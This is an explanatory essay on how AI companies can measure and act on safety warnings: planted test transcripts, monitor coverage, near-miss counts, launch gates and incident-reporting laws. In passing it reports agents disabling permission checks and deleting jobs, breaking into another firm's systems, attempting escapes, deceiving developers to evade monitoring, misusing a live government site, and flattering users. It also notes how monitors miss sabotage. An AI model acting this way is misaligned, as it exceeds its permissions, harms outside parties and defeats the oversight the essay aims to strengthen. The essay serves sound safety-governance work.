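A company can find out how many warnings it loses by planting harmful transcripts among the real ones. It knows how many it planted, so it can measure detection every week even if real cases are extremely rare. Suppose the example service plants 200 cases a week and its staff catch 150, or 75%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06,

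or six percentage points. If staff catch only 120 the next week, the drop to 60% is much too large to be chance. The monitoring team can start looking for the cause immediately instead of waiting months for enough real cases.

Planted cases can also show where warnings get lost. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of planted cases that reach a human reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. The 150 planted cases might break down as follows.

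| Stage | Cases remaining | Share that passed this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Company plants cases | 200 | – |
| Monitor flags them | 180 | 90% |
| Second filter passes them on | 160 | 89% |
| Reviewers escalate them | 150 | 94% |

Even a monitor that flagged every planted case would raise the total only to 83%, because the later stages would still lose some.

GovAI complains that outsiders cannot judge the labs' monitoring, because Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts but not how many get through to human review. The April report includes one small test of this, in which Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic and four made it through the second stage. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changes the second-stage filters without checking whether they still pass on real problems.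 A weekly test with 200 planted cases would soon expose a bad change.

The main weakness of the method is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. One of Anthropic's monitors caught 97% of attempts at hidden sabotage in one set of tests, but almost none that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR. The monitor also missed more cases when the transcript was longer. On a set of 20 difficult cases, it caught 87% when it saw them alone, 63% when a long stretch of harmless text came first, and 32% when harmless text came both before and after. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because it normally runs the monitor many times over a long transcript.

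A misleading detection rate also distorts the company's estimate of total harm. If the example service finds 30 real cases in a month and the company believes it catches 75%, the company will estimate that 40 occurred. But if real cases are harder to spot than the company assumes and the service catches only 25%, there were actually 120.

Companies can make planted cases more realistic by basing them on past incidents. OpenAI recreated situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But the model did not necessarily misbehave the same way in each rerun, and a company can replay only incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to those incidents, so they were likely to do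 well in this test.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Success against these eight threats is good evidence of success against an unexpected one only if the eight served as a "held out test set", meaning the designers had not seen them while building their defences. The monitoring team should therefore not write all the planted cases itself. Outsiders could write some and keep them secret until the test.

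### Targets for coverage, delay and unread flags

A monitor can catch a planted case only in traffic it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much of Anthropic's internal AI use the company reviewed after the fact.

| Internal traffic | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning from common agent tools | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
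| Consequential actions from common coding tools | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

A coverage target has to specify whether it counts calls or tasks. If an agent makes 100 calls to a model during a task, and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of calls, there is an 18% chance that it reads at least one of the 100. A manager could truthfully report coverage of 0.2% of calls or 18% of tasks. If the agent did something wrong in only one call, the monitor still has a 0.2% chance of reading that call, so the 18% figure makes the monitoring look much better than it is.

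The target should also apply separately to each type of work. If hacking tests make up 2% of a company's AI use, the company could leave them all unmonitored and still report 98% coverage. Some agents may not be in the records at all. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

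Time to detect is harder to use as a target, because a company can calculate it only for incidents it has found. Suppose agents break into ten systems in a year, and staff discover five of the break-ins within an hour but miss the rest. The median time to detect is under an hour. If a thorough search uncovers the other five after 200 days, the median rises to about 100 days, so a manager judged on that figure would have a good reason not to search.

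Planted cases largely solve this problem, because the company knows when it planted each one and can count any that staff miss as late. The example service could require that 70% of planted cases reach a person within 24 hours. Staff could not meet that target by looking less carefully.

Time to detect also depends on how long a company keeps its records. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 break-in in August because it still had the transcript. It is moving toward 30-day data retention for customers of its most capable models, partly because some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless. ai.rud.is points out that keeping this data conflicts with the wishes of customers who chose to have nothing stored. A company that deletes conversations immediately has to detect harm as it happens or rely on outsiders to report it.

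A target for unread flags should set a maximum age, because an average can look good while a few difficult cases wait for months. However, reviewers under pressure to clear a queue can simply dismiss flags, much as staff at Texas City ticked off tasks they hadn't done. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags after reviewers wrongly rejected some correct ones. A second reviewer could also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing what the first had decided.

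### Counting near misses

The oil industry has tried to get earlier warnings by counting less serious events. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union to develop common indicators of process safety. The result, published in 2010, is API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies can report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use Tiers 3 and 4 internally at each site. An AI company could adapt them like this:

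| Tier | Oil and chemical plants | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major releases of dangerous material | An agent breaks into another organization's systems |
| 2 | Less severe releases | An agent sends a false report to a public website |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as operating outside safe limits | A monitor blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline and management | Staff start a test without checking whether it can reach the internet |

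According to the chemical engineers' association AIChE (2016), the tiers are based on the idea that less serious incidents happen before more serious ones, so an increase in small events may be a sign that a large one is coming.

There is little good evidence on how well this works. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, found that Tier 1 and 2 events were too rare to be useful indicators at many sites. A refinery with 2,000 workers could expect one or two Tier 1 events a year, and about 80% of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. If a refinery averages one event a year and treats four in a year as a warning, it will have a false alarm about once in 50 years. But if its true rate doubles, the chance of reaching four events in any given year is only 14%.

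Tier 3 events are more common, so changes in them are easier to detect. But the standard does not define Tier 3 and 4 indicators uniformly, so one company cannot compare its figures with another's. Gomez called for research into how well different indicators predict accidents. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's training course *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value", which implies that they cannot assume the indicators have it.

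Small events are probably useful warnings only when they have the same causes as large ones, which the everyday injuries at Texas City did not. Blocked escape attempts are more promising as warnings, because an agent that tries to leave a test environment may succeed the next time it finds a weakness.

An AI company with many deployments could test this itself by checking whether projects with more blocked attempts in one quarter had more actual escapes in the next, after adjusting for how much each project used agents. For example, if blocked attempts rose from 20 in one million runs to 30 in three million, the rate would have halved. Recommended Practice 754 makes a similar adjustment by dividing incidents by hours worked, including contractors' hours.

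The company would also have to count events in which its safeguards worked. Gomez criticized the Tier 1 and 2 definitions for leaving out leak fires that workers controlled with steam and some releases during which controls "functioned as designed". Those events still show that something went wrong earlier. An AI company that counted only successful escapes would similarly discard most of its early warnings.

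A rising count can also mean that people are reporting more. If managers treat every reported near miss as a failure, the count will fall because staff stop reporting. Gomez thought the standard did too little to protect employees who report near misses, and the union had withdrawn from the drafting committee to protest its makeup. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted a later edition as an adequate response, even though the committee still lacked the variety of members the board had wanted.

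### Asking who receives each warning

STPA, the hazard analysis that Google has adopted, can help a company find out whether a warning would lead to action. A new model on the example service might start recommending dangerous fasts. The loss to prevent is a user's death or serious injury, and the hazard state is that the model is giving this advice. The controller is an on-call safety engineer, who can restore the previous model and gets feedback from the monitor and from users' complaints. One unsafe control action would be leaving the new model running.

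Klein and colleagues teach engineers to ask how such a failure to act could happen, first assuming that the feedback is correct and then that it is wrong, late or missing. They also ask what could go wrong after the engineer gives the order. Many of the answers they collected for ordinary outages apply here with small changes.

| Problem | How it could happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer gets the warning but does nothing | Two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond | One named person on duty at any time |
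| The engineer misreads the warning | The monitor has a reputation for false alarms, or the engineer blames a fasting craze | A set number of confirmed cases that requires a rollback |
| The warning never arrives | A contractor files the complaint in the wrong queue, or false flags bury it | Weekly test complaints through every route |
| The rollback does not start | The engineer lacks permission, or the order waits behind other releases | A permission check at the start of each shift, and priority for emergencies |
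| The rollback does not help | The old model no longer runs, or gives the same advice | Regular rehearsals that also test the old model |

The last problem is a realistic one. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it restored an earlier version that also flattered users.

In this analysis, a warning is incomplete until somebody has acted on it, and most monitoring figures do not measure whether anybody has. A company could test the whole sequence by planting a convincing case and timing how long the engineer takes to get to the point of restoring the old model. The June alert at OpenAI would have passed a test that stopped at detection, since a tool raised it and responders investigated, but it would have failed a test that required responders to find out whether agents had taken control of the server.

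Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took a few engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of ways things could go wrong. But a long list of possible problems does not show how many accidents the method prevented.

STPA can also miss harms. Its users start by listing unacceptable losses, so they don't analyze a loss that nobody lists. Someone also has to update the diagram whenever the system changes. A diagram of OpenAI's evaluation drawn before agents started leaving one another notes would have shown each agent working alone. Engineers then have to choose which problems to fix. Klein and colleagues sort fixes by effort and impact, and call those with high effort and low impact "thankless tasks". When no one knows how often a harm occurs, its impact is largely a guess, so a safety fix that takes a lot of effort can easily end up among the thankless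 tasks.

### When safety numbers become a ritual

The most serious objection to these targets is that people will learn to meet them without making anyone safer. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, explored this problem in a 1997 book about the spread of auditing. Auditors often cannot examine an organization's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. Organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. Sometimes these systems have little effect on the work, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone. In other cases the audit changes the work, but people concentrate on whatever leaves a good record.

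An AI company could end up in either situation. Its safety team might report that the monitor catches 95% of planted cases, covers 98% of traffic and leaves no flag unread for more than two days. But the planted cases might be too easy, the uncovered 2% might contain the most dangerous tests, and reviewers might dismiss difficult flags. Power draws mainly on accounting and public services, and does not show how often this happens. It can happen even when lives are at stake, as it did when some English ambulance trusts "corrected" their response times.

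AI models can game safety measures too. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor flags its behavior, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. When Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for use during training, it changed the design to avoid creating this incentive.

Several very different measures are harder to game than one. If reviewers clear their queue by dismissing flags, the age of unread flags falls, but so does the share of planted cases they escalate. If engineers tune the monitor to recognize planted cases, its detection rate rises, but outsiders will keep finding incidents it missed. The measures need to come from different people, because a team that controls all of them can make them agree.

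Two independent sources can also be used to estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose the monitor finds 30 harmful incidents in a month and users report 20, of which ten are on both lists. The monitor has found half of the incidents that users reported. If it also found half of all the others, there were 60 in total:

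30 × 20 / 10 = 60.

The two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 more went unnoticed. This estimate is valid only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. But monitors and people both tend to notice obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, so the formula would imply that it had missed nothing.

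Adding safety measures also creates work, which can crowd out safety work that isn't measured. An engineer who answers safety pages all day has as little time to read odd transcripts as one who answers outage pages. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured part of safety could reduce effort on the rest, as it may have done at Texas City. Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer caught the attention of Anthropic's staff because it was strange, and no target for coverage or response time would have led them to look for it. A company could make room for this kind of reading by giving experienced staff a few hours a week with transcripts, without a pager or a quota for findings.

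## Who can stop a launch, and who outside must be told

A researcher who finds something alarming in those transcripts may have no power to delay a release. Thiokol could have vetoed Challenger's last launch, but that decision belonged to its managers, and the engineers who opposed the launch could only argue against it. Some remedies therefore change who makes the decision, or require a company to tell outsiders when something has gone wrong.

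### Conditions set before the results are in

A launch gate is a condition that a model must meet before release. It works best if the company sets it before anyone sees the test results, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason why a bad result doesn't count.

Suppose the example service releases a new model only if it completes 3,000 test conversations about medicines without recommending a dangerous dose. A model that makes this mistake once in a thousand conversations has a 5% chance of passing. But if the team can make a trivial change and try again with fresh conversations, the chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is 51%, so the rule has to limit the number of attempts.

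A rule that can block a launch has to specify who can waive it. NASA had such a rule for shuttle launches in 1985, but the same center that imposed it waived it for six flights in a row. An AI company could require someone outside the launch team to sign each waiver, and have every waiver expire after one release.

Barkett and colleagues recommend choosing safeguards using a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a launch that it has ended badly and write down a plausible chain of decisions that led there. They also want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, so that an earlier launch without trouble is treated as a precedent but not as proof that the new models are safe.

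A gate at public release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but its point about timing is sound. A company needs another gate before its own staff and agents start using a model widely.

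### Permission to object and power to decide

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan regardless of what that person believes. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested three versions of this role in small laboratory groups, and none stimulated the group's thinking as well as a member who sincerely disagreed. A related experiment by Nemeth and others found signs that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

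These experiments measured ideas rather than accidents, and the participants had no product to launch. Assigned critics may also be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. Still, a launch meeting would probably gain more from a tester who is actually worried than from a colleague assigned to object. Kroll and colleagues suggest that organizations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault, which might keep real dissenters from leaving.

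Dissent has little effect if the people in charge can ignore it. In the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, employees followed procedure when they raised concerns, and so did the managers who overruled them. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up through people who are not responsible for the launch.

If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, someone would have had to write down why the company was releasing an update that its testers thought felt off. A manager could still have written one dismissive line, but the record would have shown who accepted the risk and whether the concern about flattery ever left the testers' Slack channel.

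Barkett and colleagues also want safety staff to report to someone who has no launch date to meet, and to be able to delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. But such a team may have less influence on daily operations, as Simon warned could happen with separate planning units.

Giving more people a veto means more good updates get blocked. If five people can each block an update, and each would wrongly block 5% of the good ones independently, 23% of good updates would be blocked. An aircraft carrier can let its lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing because the pilot can circle and try again. An AI company could similarly let any tester hold an update for two days, but let only a small group impose longer delays. In the earlier example, testers doubted 12 of 40 updates, so the holds would total 24 days.

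### Who decides at the AI labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. Five of the nine have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and the index describes who has authority under each.

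| Company | Authority over a release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has a Responsible Scaling Officer, outside checks on whether it follows its procedures, and outside reviews of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Has a Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders can override |
| Google DeepMind | Has not made clear which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives |
| Meta | Gives its board no specified power over deployment decisions |
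| xAI | Has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, but the board can reverse their decision.

The grades are partly a matter of opinion. Seven outside experts assigned them without fixed weights, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies whose customers can download a model and add their own controls. The findings about authority are less open to dispute because anyone can compare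 them with the published frameworks.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges in those frameworks to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The third version only commits it to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

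The companies' reasoning is plausible, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company's limits depend on its rivals' limits, the least careful company can lead all the others to loosen theirs. One of the index's reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A rule that applied to every company would avoid this. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but neither offered to go first, and their proposals left open what would trigger a pause.

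Companies have kept some commitments that were expensive to keep. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that its policy required them for this model. The protections made the model more expensive to run but did not stop the launch.

In the clearest recent case of someone stopping a release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The department acted under export-control rules, which lawmakers did not write to control AI launches.

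A gate also depends on who judges whether a model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about this after months of study, a company under pressure to launch can easily conclude that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

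### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has half a century of experience in reporting near misses to outsiders. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

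The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the industry to urgent hazards and put reports in a public database. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA will normally impose no fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

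People have filed more than two million reports with NASA, which says it has never revealed who sent one. Deaths in airline accidents have fallen greatly since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. The reports also don't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous, no-fault system for AI. It would probably uncover hazards that companies miss, but AI differs from aviation in ways that complicate reporting. Pilots have a strong personal reason to care about hazards because they are on the plane. An AI engineer who reports a reckless launch usually has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so a promise of no fines offers little protection. Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because perhaps a dozen people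 know about a particular flaw in an unreleased model, while thousands of pilots could have misread the same instruction.

### Reporting duties in California and Europe

Two laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act places a separate reporting duty on makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

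| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What companies must report | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
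| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A voluntary European code of practice makes the EU deadline more precise. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The penalties also differ greatly, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million.

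SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The attack killed or injured no one, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is the law's deception provision, which applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about both conditions. The EU's law also has a gap, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

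An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, the law leaves out most near misses, the events that ASRS was created to collect.

SB 53 also covers authority inside the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the company still writes the promises and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible.

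A large developer must also let certain employees raise concerns anonymously, give them monthly updates on its investigation and share the concerns with its directors every quarter. This is close to the written answers that Barkett and colleagues propose, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who came across three odd transcripts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

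The US federal government has begun to ask for reports too. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies then published practices for responding to incidents, but these are voluntary.

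### Deadlines and the incentive to search

A total outage on the example service would page an engineer in under a minute, while SB 53 usually gives a company 15 days to report an incident. More importantly, those 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident, whereas the time to the page is measured from when requests begin to fail. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in in August, so even if the law had covered that incident, the deadline would have fallen in August or September.

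A legal deadline makes a discovered incident harder to set aside, because someone has to decide whether it must be reported and may have to explain that decision later. It helps much less with an unexplained alert. OpenAI's responders would have had to recognize their June 2026 alert as part of a serious incident before any deadline applied.

The duty to report could even discourage companies from searching. Suppose a company suspects that its agents have harmed someone, and that reporting the incident would cost it $2 million in legal work and bad publicity. If it doesn't search its logs, there is a chance q that an outsider will expose the incident, which would cost it $10 million. Leaving aside the cost of the search, a company that cares only about money will search if

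2 < 10q,

or if the chance of exposure is above 20%. A bigger fine for late reports would not change this calculation, because a company that never discovers an incident is never late.

Several other measures would give companies more reason to look for safety problems. Whistleblowers and outside investigators raise the chance that problems will be exposed anyway. Lenient treatment of companies that report their own problems makes searching less risky, much as the FAA's leniency does for pilots. A law could also require monitoring directly. Under SB 53, failing to monitor is a violation only if the company's own framework promises monitoring.

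In a 2025 post on what companies should share, METR accepted that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur. It suggested that companies could share sensitive findings with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of publishing everything.

The events of 2026 offer some evidence that disclosure can also encourage companies to search for incidents. OpenAI's public report of the Hugging Face break-in gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records. But both companies had reputations for safety to protect, and a less visible developer might have kept quiet. Beginning in 2027, California's emergency office must publish annual anonymized summaries of the reports it reviews. Low numbers in those summaries will be hard to interpret, because they could mean either few incidents or little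 searching.

### Investigators who need permission

Incident reports seldom explain why a model misbehaved. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

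An investigation of this kind would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then trace the behavior to its cause, such as particular training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

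METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fell well short of this. Two of its staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR says they concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and locked it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in similar situations.

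Access also depends on the company's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much greater access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that there had been redactions, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

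Barkett and colleagues prefer the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Uber's fatal crash. The board is independent of both the industry and its regulator, publishes its findings and doesn't need a company's permission to investigate. For AI, they want evaluators who have guaranteed access and aren't funded by the companies they evaluate.

People could still distrust investigators who are independent of the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they are a good reason to have more than one group of investigators and to publish as much of the evidence as possible.

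### Delay, too many reports and secrecy

Companies can fairly object that gates and vetoes would slow them down, since these are meant to slow some launches. The objection is weaker against incident reports. Under SB 53, a first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The company can file an amended report when it learns more. Someone could write the first report in an hour, so it need not take engineers away from the investigation.

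A broad duty to report could also send the authorities more trivial cases than they could read. If the example service had to report each of its monitor's 10,000 daily flags, an office that could read 50 reports a day would need 200 days to read one day's flags. Requiring reports only for narrowly defined events would avoid this problem but exclude near misses. A compromise would require individual reports of serious incidents and only monthly statistics for the rest, such as the number of escape attempts that monitors blocked per million runs.

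Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer, because incident reports can reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". SB 53 accommodates such concerns by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. It also lets companies redact the safety documents they publish if they describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

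But secrecy recreates the problem United Airlines had in 1974. If a lab reports an incident to California in February 2027 and says nothing publicly, its competitors may learn of it only from an anonymized summary in 2028. An office that receives confidential reports could warn other developers within days, describing the danger without naming the company, as NASA does with urgent hazards.
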